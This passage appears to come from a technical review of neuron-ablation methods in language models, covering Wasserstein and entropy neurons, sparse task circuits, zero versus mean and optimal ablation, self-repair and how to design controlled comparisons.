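$$p_i' = \max(p_i, 0)$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, $p_i$ is the gate result. Since SiLU(0) is 0, the change sets a neuron's output to zero whenever its gate result is negative and has no effect otherwise. The researchers applied the change to the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each layer.

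Changing 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity on WikiText-2 in Llama and Mistral, while in Qwen it took 5%. The same change to random neurons had a much smaller effect.

Massive activations probably don't explain this damage. The neurons that create them have large positive gate results on the tokens where they spike, and the change doesn't alter positive gate results. The selected neurons also aren't mainly ones with rare, extreme values. In each layer of Llama, Kong and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance with the top 1% by kurtosis, which is high for heavy-tailed distributions. The overlap between the two sets, measured by the Jaccard index, was between 0.08 and 0.28, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty.

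The paper doesn't compare the neurons it studies with the supernodes, which also make up 1% of each layer. It doesn't rank neurons by activation either, so some of those it studies may be very active overall. But it does show that part of the importance of the neurons it studies comes from gate values that never exceed 0.28 in size.

### Equal perplexity, different losses

A model with twice the perplexity might be worse at everything, including grammar, so Kong and colleagues compared two damaged models with about the same perplexity. In one, they changed the Wasserstein neurons, which make up 1% of all neurons. In the other, the control, they zeroed the negative pre-activations of the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance, adding more neurons until the perplexity matched. This took about 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. In Llama, that is roughly 5,000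 neurons per layer, compared with 143 Wasserstein neurons.

They tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP covers many kinds of grammar, while TSE concentrates on three: agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. The last row for each model is its average score on eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

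| Model | Test | Intact | 1% Wasserstein neurons | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| | TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| | Eight other tests | 73.8% | 69.9% | 63.3% |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| | TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% |
| | Eight other tests | 73.2% | 72.3% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| | TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
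| | Eight other tests | 74.9% | 72.9% | 73.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, Kong and colleagues found what they call a double dissociation, in which each kind of damage mainly harms a different ability. Changing the Wasserstein neurons brought TSE accuracy close to chance but lowered scores on the other tests much less. The control left grammar intact, raising TSE scores slightly, but lowered scores on the other tests by 8 to 11 points.

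The two kinds of damage can raise perplexity by the same amount because perplexity depends only on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose that grammatical words and punctuation make up 30% of a text. Adding 1 nat to the loss on each of them raises the average by 0.3 nats, and adding 0.43 nats to the loss on each of the remaining tokens raises it by about the same amount. In Llama, changing the Wasserstein neurons added more loss than the control did on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, but not on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

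An average over general benchmarks can be just as misleading. In Mistral, the eight-test average fell by less than one point while TSE accuracy fell by 30 points.

None of these tests requires the model to write an answer, so the format problems that made the keystone results hard to interpret don't arise here. There are other weaknesses:

- Qwen doesn't show the double dissociation. Changing its Wasserstein neurons did more harm to grammar, but the average of the other tests was also slightly lower than in the control, and each kind of damage was the worse one on four of the eight.
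- TruthfulQA is an exception in all three models. The Wasserstein neurons mattered more for it than the control neurons did.
- The benchmarks for Llama used a control with 40% of the neurons, although the reported match was at 35%. If 35% was the better match, the control model was slightly too damaged, which would exaggerate its losses on the general tests. It wouldn't explain why the control kept its grammar.

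The control also changes 20 to 50 times as many neurons as the main experiment, so the type of neuron is not the only difference between them. Small disturbances spread over thousands of neurons might harm factual knowledge more than grammar, regardless of which neurons are changed. A better test would use another small group, perhaps the most active neurons, whose negative values do the same total damage, and check whether grammar suffers as much.

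Changing the Wasserstein neurons in only the first four of Llama's 32 layers raised the error rate on words like "ever" by 20%. Changing them in later groups of layers did less grammatical damage. Kong and colleagues also followed the same 5% of neurons in Pythia-1.4B through training. As training moved these neurons' distributions further from a bell curve, removing their negative values harmed grammar more. There was little or no such trend for the control neurons.

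They also found that zeroing negative values does more damage in Llama layers that separate more pairs of tokens using two negative values. They treat this result as only suggestive, because zeroing makes both members of such a pair identical and is therefore bound to affect these pairs most, whether or not they matter for grammar.

### Sign and size

Kong and colleagues also replaced SiLU with ReLU on only the positive side of the same neurons, so that a gate result of 1 gave 1 instead of 0.73. This made very little difference. Zeroing the positive side did more harm than zeroing the negative side, so larger gate values still matter more overall, even in neurons selected for the unusual shape of their distributions.

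The most damaging change kept the size of the negative values but reversed their sign, so a SiLU output of −0.27 became 0.27. Changing 2% of the neurons this way raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign carries essential information and that reversing it is worse than removing the value.

Reversing a value doesn't fully separate sign from size, though, because it changes the layer's output twice as much as zeroing does. If the rise in loss grows with the square of that change, reversing should raise the loss four times as much. Zeroing the negative values of 2% of the neurons raised the loss by about 0.7 nats in Llama and Mistral, so reversing them should raise it by about 2.8 nats, to a perplexity near 104, but the actual rise was 5.9 nats. The larger change in output may therefore account for about half of the damage, or more if this estimate is too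 low for such a large change.

The seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed the opposite result, with sign reversal doing far less harm than zeroing. The model seems to need those neurons mainly for the size of their output, whereas the Wasserstein neurons' output has to point in the right direction.

Damage from removing a mechanism in a trained model also doesn't show that every model needs that mechanism. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests this for large positive gate values. Suppressing them after training raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.40 nats in a 9-million-parameter SwiGLU model and by 0.12 to 0.96 nats in a 30-million-parameter one, depending on the method. But models trained from the start with a gate that blocks large positive values reached nearly the same loss as SwiGLU models. Models can probably learn to do without negative gate values too,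 since ReLU models get no signal from them and, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, must learn grammar in another way.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer have very long write vectors but barely affect which token the model predicts. Earlier researchers named them entropy neurons because changing their activations changes the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these neurons do.

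After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2 Small, the vector has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

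That would be pointless without the normalisation. Writing in an unused direction makes the vector longer, and the normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number. If the vector had length $r$ and the neurons add a perpendicular vector of length $b$ in an unused direction, every logit shrinks by the same factor:

$$\text{new logit} = \frac{\text{old logit}}{\sqrt{1 + (b/r)^2}}$$

With $b = r$, the factor is about 0.71. For an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

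| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 2.83 | 76.8% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 1.41 | 18.7% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 4.5% |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. The loss rises by 0.12 nats if A is the correct token and falls by 1.05 nats if C is correct. Such a neuron works as a hedge, raising the loss slightly when the model is right and lowering it much more when the model is badly wrong.

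To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the absolute change in loss. They repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two measurements were about the same for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Pythia models.

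Several measures of importance would be misleading for entropy neurons. An activation norm leaves out the length of the write vector, which accounts for much of an entropy neuron's effect, and even the contribution norm can't distinguish an entropy neuron from one that strongly promotes a particular word. The usual estimate of a neuron's direct effect on the logits would make an entropy neuron look nearly useless. Next-token accuracy would too, because scaling all logits equally never changes which is highest. Perplexity does reflect the neuron's effect, since it depends on the probabilities themselves.

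The loss measurement averages absolute changes, so it counts increases and decreases in loss alike. A large average means that a neuron affects many predictions, not necessarily that the model would be worse without it. The study is also limited to the last layer, where only the normalisation and the unembedding come between a neuron and the prediction.

The paper describes a second group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. In Pythia-410M, they move the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies in the training data, which the model defaults to when it is unsure. These neurons also adjust confidence without adding much information about the particular text.

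### The same neurons without normalisation

If entropy neurons work only through the normalisation, they should have no effect in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from GPT-2. They replaced the normalisation steps one at a time with division by a fixed number, instead of one that depends on the current vector, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. GPT-2 Medium ended with a loss of 2.764 nats on web text, compared with 2.739 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation.

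The original model and both versions had the same three strongest entropy neurons, judged by their long write vectors and even effect on all logits. Replacing the activation of any of these neurons with its mean raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. A neuron can therefore lose its importance because another part of the model has changed, even though its write vector is still long.

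The effect of the three neurons was also much weaker in the copy with normalisation, which makes the evidence less clear-cut. The extra training accounts for some of the decline but not all of it, since the effect disappeared completely only in the model without normalisation, as the mechanism predicts.

That model was also more confident than it should have been. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. (The paper gives the original figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the entropy neurons would make a model overconfident, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for that to be the only cause.

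### Neurons that matter for one task

A neuron's importance can also depend on the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Their measure of success, $m$, was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. They scored each neuron by

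$$\left(a(x) - a(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ are its activations on the two openings. The gradient comes from a simplified version of the model that treats the attention weights, the normalisation's divisor and part of SiLU as constants. Unlike the gradient-based estimate of damage to the overall loss, the score keeps its sign and concerns only the choice between two words.

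A neuron can have a large activation, or a large change in activation, and still get a low score. For example, a neuron whose activation is 1 on one opening and 9 on the other scores only 0.008 if the gradient is 0.001, because the verb hardly depends on it.

Arora and colleagues call the top-scoring neurons a circuit. They first replace the activations of all the other neurons with their means and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every neuron at its mean. They then replace only the circuit's neurons with their means, which should reduce the score to 0. With a circuit of about 200 neurons, out of 458,752 in the model, the first score was close to 1 and the second close to 0. The 200 includes a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it is part of the circuit.

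When the researchers built circuits from outputs of the down matrix instead of hidden units, they needed about 100 times as many. They suggest the same reason as Voita and colleagues, that the nonlinearity encourages hidden units to have distinct roles.

The circuit's small size doesn't show that the model could work with only 200 neurons, because attention still runs normally in the test and the other neurons keep their average outputs. If these are averages for each position, as the separate counting suggests, they would also preserve the extreme activations at the first token. The test sentences follow four simple templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each. A neuron outside the circuit has little effect on the choice between "is" and "are" in these sentences, but it could still be essential for other text.

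In a harder task, Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Thirteen of the 23 had negative activations, so a search for large positive activations would miss them.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Since they chose a factor between −4 and 4 for each group, some of these results may come from amplifying or reversing neurons instead of removing them. But scaling a single neuron in the "say a capital" group by a factor between zero and two was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in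 most of a set of 50 similar questions.

The researchers didn't test a circuit made of the most active neurons, so these experiments don't show how poorly selecting neurons by activation size would have performed. They excluded 12 neurons by hand from the circuits for Dallas and their other case studies. These neurons are always active and scored highly on every task and at many positions, so they seemed to offer no information about any particular task. Leaving them out is reasonable when explaining how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, but they might be among the most damaging neurons to remove in a test of general perplexity.

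## How the ablation method and the controls change the result

Deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting its activation to zero, and later layers process that zero like any other value. This matters most for always-active neurons, such as the 12 that Arora and colleagues left out of their circuits, because they may never output zero in normal use. Part of the damage from zeroing them can therefore come from giving later layers an unusual value.

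### Lost information and misleading information

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can harm a model. "Deletion" is the loss of the information the original activation carried about the text. "Spoofing" is harm caused by the replacement value itself, which may make later layers respond as if the text were different, or may conflict with the model's other activations and produce a state that never occurred in training.

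Suppose a neuron outputs 8 on French text and 0 on English text. Setting it to 0 on a French passage removes evidence that the passage is French and also gives later layers evidence that it is English. Setting it to 4 on all text removes the same information but gives later layers a value they have never received from that neuron. Neither constant carries any information about the language, so if one does more damage than the other, the difference must come from spoofing.

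Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) give a similar account in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They suppose that each unit has a default value, usually near zero, and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Replacing the unit's activation with any constant loses the same information, but a constant further from the default adds more noise to the residual stream.

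An experiment on what a neuron contributes should try to measure the effect of deletion alone. Setting activations to zero has a practical advantage when the goal is a smaller model, but other constants need only slightly more storage. Because write vectors are fixed, the constant activations $c_i$ of all the removed neurons in a layer add up to one constant vector, $\sum_i c_i v_i$, however many neurons are removed. Storing that vector takes 4,096 numbers per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, while deleting a single neuron saves 12,288.

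### Why zero ablation favours active neurons

The table shows the average squared change in activation for two invented neurons under four kinds of replacement. The first neuron outputs 10 on 80% of tokens and 15 on the rest. The second outputs 0 where the first outputs 10, and 5 where the first outputs 15.

| Replacement | Neuron that outputs 10 or 15 | Neuron that outputs 0 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
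| Zero | 125 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Most common value | 5 | 5 |
| Value from a random other token | 8 | 8 |

The two neurons carry the same information, since each activation determines the other. But zeroing disturbs the first neuron 25 times as much as the second, while the other methods disturb both equally. Replacing an activation with a random value disturbs the neuron twice as much as replacing it with the neuron's mean, because both the original and the replacement vary.

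Ranking neurons by activation norm and then zeroing them is partly circular, because the highest-ranked neurons are the ones whose outputs zeroing changes most. Most neurons in SwiGLU models output values close to zero on most tokens, so it matters little whether their outputs are replaced with zero or with the mean. The bias therefore mainly affects comparisons between the highest-ranked neurons and the rest.

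*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, interprets a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs a head's complete output, including its average. The study still used zero ablation, partly because the versions of mean ablation tried in a pilot often barely distinguished between groups of heads.

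### How much the replacement value changes the result

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model. They find it by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. This includes randomly drawn values, because their expected damage is an average over the constants they are drawn from, and none of those constants does less damage than the best one.

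They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone. The model should predict "John". The counterfactual method replaces a component's output with what it produces when the sentence has different names. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, not single neurons.

| Method | Replacement | Damage relative to optimal | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
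|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Resampled | Output on a random other input | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | Average output on the altered inputs | 3.2 times | 0.833 |
| Mean | Average output on the original inputs | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | Output on the matching altered input | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal | Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The damage figures are for the median component, where about 89% of the damage from zero ablation can be avoided without giving the model any information about the input. That share is spoofing by Li and Janson's definition. The ablation method also changes which components look important, as the correlation of 0.590 shows. Counterfactual replacement is a useful standard here because it keeps most of the sentence's information, but it needs matched pairs of inputs, which don't exist for ordinary text.

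For one neuron and a small disturbance, the Fisher-style estimate gives the best constant directly. Replacing activation $a$ with $c$ costs about $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(a-c)^2 s^2]$, where $s$ is the gradient with respect to the activation. The cost is lowest at

$$c^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The best constant is an average of the neuron's activations that gives more weight to tokens where the loss is more sensitive to the neuron. If sensitivity is unrelated to activation, this average equals the ordinary mean. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the others, and the weight $s^2$ is 4 when the neuron is active and 1 when it isn't. The mean is 1, but the best constant is about 3.1. The estimated damage is 20 with zero, 16.7 with the mean and 13.8 with the best constant. The choice of constant matters fairly little for this neuron because it usually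 outputs 0 and most of the damage comes from losing the information in its activations.

Even the best constant may cause some spoofing, because if a component normally conveys strong, exact information, there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown". The same problem affects a neuron that spikes on the first token, since it needs one value there and another elsewhere. Li and Janson also warn that optimised constants could activate a route that the model didn't previously use for the task, which would make the removed component look less important than it was.

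The differences between replacement methods remain large when researchers remove most of a model at once. Li and Janson searched for small sets of connections between components that could do the Mary-and-John task alone, and replaced everything else with constants or other values. With 1,000 connections left intact, optimal replacement did 32% less damage than counterfactual replacement, 62% less than mean replacement and 88% less than resampling.

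### Peak ablation

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest using each unit's most common activation, which they call its peak. They sort a unit's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. For a neuron with a steady default and occasional spikes, this value stays at the default, while the spikes pull the mean away from it.

The test of the method used randomly chosen attention units, which are the numbers an attention block computes just before its output matrix. The resampled values for these units came from random characters, random tokens or text written by another model. The table gives the loss after replacing half of the units. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, while RoBERTa fills in masked words.

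| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 | 3.75 |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 | 5.19 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 | 5.33 |
| From random characters | 4.53 | 4.52 | 8.68 |
| From random tokens | 4.89 | 4.71 | 7.85 |
| From generated text | 4.26 | 5.88 | 10.09 |

Peak replacement did best in all three models, but it was only slightly better than replacement with the mean or zero, and the ranges across three random selections of units partly overlapped. Resampling was much worse. In Mistral and RoBERTa, values from readable generated text did the most harm, perhaps because half of the units then represented a coherent but different text. The ranking of the methods can also change with the number of units removed. When 90% were replaced in RoBERTa, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss, 11.32, compared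 with 13.53 for peak replacement.

Despite these results, the choice between zero and other constants may still matter for the most active feed-forward neurons. Most of the attention units have distributions centred on zero, so zero, mean and peak replacements are similar for them, and a random selection includes few exceptions. Pochinkov and colleagues avoided feed-forward neurons because these neurons' activation functions favour positive values, which makes analysis harder. In a model that also classifies images, they found no significant difference between the three constants.

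### Tests on newer models

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly found that zero and mean ablation give similar results, but several of them couldn't have revealed much of a difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found almost the same results with both methods in most models. However, it seems to have replaced every ablated unit's activation with a single average over all units in all layers. That average was almost zero in those models, so mean ablation was nearly identical to zero ablation. Under mean ablation, removing the units selected for grammar lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but removing random units lowered it by 5.82%.

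In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), setting the activations of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero lowered its score on school maths problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with their mean lowered it by 36.3%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced damaged weights instead of activations. Compared with setting the weights to zero, using the average weight of the whole matrix typically changed the measured disturbance by only about 2%, because that average is close to zero, while using column averages changed it by about 55%.

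Mean ablation isn't always less disruptive or more reliable than zero ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two methods on neurons in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Mean ablation consistently gave more variable results, so the researchers used zero ablation for the rest of their experiments.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested feed-forward neurons in six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they compared two versions of each problem and used a score like that of Arora and colleagues to select the top 0.1% of neurons. They then replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the other version of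 the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

That conclusion is fairly robust because Han and colleagues compare how zeroing one set of neurons affects different tasks, so any general damage from zeroing affects both sides of the comparison. Comparing the most active neurons with the least active ones does not control for this damage, because zeroing disturbs the two sets by very different amounts.

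### Zero as an uncontrolled dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how the effect of replacing an individual feed-forward neuron's activation depends on the replacement value. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in only one fact, and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons strongly influenced the answer. Replacing their activations with the values from the other statement in the pair reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 53% to 57%.

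To compare replacements, they put them all on one scale. If a neuron outputs $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its opposite, replacing its activation with $v$ gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron that favours the answer "true" outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is 4. Zeroing gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it normally does on the false one. On the false statement, zeroing gives a dose of +2, which strengthens a signal that was already correct. The model would lean towards "false" in both cases. Replacing the activation with 4 would remove the signal without favouring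 either answer.

Setting a neuron to zero is neutral only if its two values average to zero, which Ahmad and colleagues say is rare for neurons specialised in the task. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but not for every pair, and they found doses of up to 5.1 in size. A large dose can still be a small change in activation, because the scale divides by the difference between the neuron's two values, which can be tiny. With resampling from a balanced set of statements, the new value is about equally likely to come from a statement with the same answer or the opposite one.

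### Self-repair

Spoofing exaggerates a component's importance, but ablation can also understate it because later parts of the model sometimes make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair when they removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual statements.

A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and later layers run on the replacement. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose information they rely on. At middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed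 1.0 to the logit would seem to contribute only about 0.3 by its total effect.

Some of the repair came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the model's top answer and suppressed it less when it had less support. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain why it learned to compensate.

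Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models that included Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model overcompensated, giving the correct token a higher logit than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of the repair besides changes in later attention heads.

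The normalisation before the model's final output is one way the model partly compensates for a removed attention head. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual stream vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation changed the vector's length most, and in one head it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Zero ablation therefore may not exaggerate a head's importance on every token.

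The other cause is a small number of feed-forward neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons involved differ between texts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

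Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair is this kind of erasure, already present in the intact model, and that components don't switch on in response to damage. They tested 81 neurons and other directions that read from the one or two influential neurons in each model. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the influential neurons' signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

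This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those cases, but it concerns one task and a narrow range of doses. The researchers also chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth. They acknowledge that a component would not fit their account if it were inactive in the intact model and started working only after damage. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, any one of which could keep the model working, show that real redundancy also exists.

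Self-repair can make a heavily used neuron look unimportant, which is a problem when the goal is to find which neurons the intact model uses. It matters less for pruning, where a neuron that the model can compensate for is a good candidate for deletion. Rushing and Nanda add that importance is so unevenly distributed that even a large underestimate usually won't move a major component to the bottom of a ranking. But such an underestimate could easily change the order of components with moderate effects, and compensation that works after one neuron is removed may fail after a thousand are removed.

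### Encoding information and using it

Ablation and a ranking can also disagree because a model may hold information without using it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied this in a multilingual version of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, not feed-forward hidden units. They ranked these coordinates by how much each reveals about grammatical attributes, such as verb tense.

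Information is *encoded* in a set of coordinates if another program, called a probe, can learn to read it from them. The model *uses* the information if changing those coordinates changes its output in the corresponding way. For example, changing the coordinates that encode tense should turn "makes" into "made" and leave the word's other properties unchanged. The ranking that gave a probe the best accuracy wasn't the best at finding coordinates that could produce such changes.

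Zeroing coordinates was a poor test of whether the model uses them. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's errors. When errors appeared, they were mostly common words or punctuation, not the intended grammatical changes. In some cases, zeroing from the bottom of a ranking even produced more of the intended changes than zeroing from the top.

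They then shifted the same kinds of coordinates towards their average values for the other grammatical form, instead of zeroing them. With 50 coordinates selected for Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing caused errors on 1% of words and no correct changes of gender. Shifting the same coordinates caused errors on 49% of words, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with a different gender. The rankings also became consistent, with coordinates from the top always working better than those from the bottom.

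The shift was up to eight times the difference between the two averages, much larger than a normal change of gender would produce. The result shows that these coordinates can control gender, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them in ordinary text. Still, the contrast between 1% and 49% shows that a small effect from zeroing can be due as much to the choice of intervention as to the choice of units.

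A neuron's activation norm doesn't measure what the neuron encodes or whether the model uses it. A neuron with a large constant output encodes nothing about the text, while one that outputs 0.1 for present tense and 0.2 for past tense encodes tense perfectly. The second neuron's importance depends on whether later layers respond to that difference.

### Retraining after removal

All of these tests measure damage immediately after removal. Retraining the network after removal tests whether the rest of it can learn to do without the missing part. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They use "neuron" to mean a single weight and rank weights by absolute value, so their results are not direct evidence about neurons with large activations in language models.

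The researchers tested LeNet-5, a small early classifier, and two much deeper ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They sorted each network's weights into ten groups from largest to smallest, set one group at a time to zero, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the training data while keeping the removed weights at zero. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights.

The two ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy on a ten-category image set after losing the largest 10% of their weights. That is the same as guessing, and retraining didn't help. The abstract describes a smaller loss, of 10% to 20% below the baseline. The networks recovered well after losing any other tenth of their weights. When Chen and colleagues divided the largest 10% more finely, they found that the permanent damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully after losing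 the other bands of large weights.

Surprisingly, a network with 90% of its weights can't learn anything in 20 passes. One possible explanation is the scale factors in the ResNets' normalisation layers, which are usually much larger than ordinary weights. They make up about 0.04% of the parameters in a standard ResNet-18 and 0.11% in a ResNet-50, close to the critical band. If the ranking included them, holding them at zero would block the signal through the network and leave little for retraining to learn from. LeNet-5 has no such layers, and its accuracy stayed above chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the loss of capacity may cause some of the failure. They report no measure of variation between runs.

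If a network recovers after retraining, that also doesn't show that the removed part was unimportant, because retraining may have adjusted other weights to do the same job. Siam and colleagues pruned maths and code models and restored much of the lost accuracy with a short period of retraining, but the models had clearly depended on the deleted neurons before then. Results with and without retraining should therefore be kept separate.

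### What a sound comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter removes the 143 most active neurons from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and, in a separate run, the 143 least active. The experimenter should repeat each removal with at least three replacement values: zero, the neuron's mean activation and an optimised constant. If removing the most active group does 20 times as much damage as removing a random group when both are set to zero, but only twice as much when both are set to optimised constants, most of the difference came from using zeros. Optimising takes less compute than it might seem, because the constants for all removed neurons in a layer combine into one vector, which the experimenter can train directly. The first token needs its own vector, because otherwise the loss of a massive activation there could dominate the result.

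Random controls should remove the same number of neurons from each layer as the group under test, so that one fragile layer can't explain the difference. Matching by activation is harder, since no other neurons are as active as the most active ones. The experimenter can compare them with the next 143 most active neurons, and with a larger group of less active neurons that has the same total squared contribution. For neurons chosen by some other measure, such as loss sensitivity, each control neuron should come from the same layer as the neuron it is matched to and have a similar activation norm.

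A few random draws may not be enough. If a model has three essential neurons, a random 1% of neurons includes at least one of them about 3% of the time. Five draws would have an 86% chance of missing all three, and random removal would then look harmless and very consistent. With 100 draws, the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. A single catastrophic draw can dominate the average, so the experimenter should also report the median and the full spread. Resampled replacement values should be drawn repeatedly too. McGrath and colleagues used values from 15 other prompts for each test because individual replacements gave very different results.

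The experiment should also cover a range of removal sizes, from a single neuron to half the layer. Removing one neuron at a time can miss neurons that compensate for each other's loss, while removing half of them can hide differences among the removed neurons. The best method at one size may not be the best at another, as happened with peak replacement in RoBERTa.

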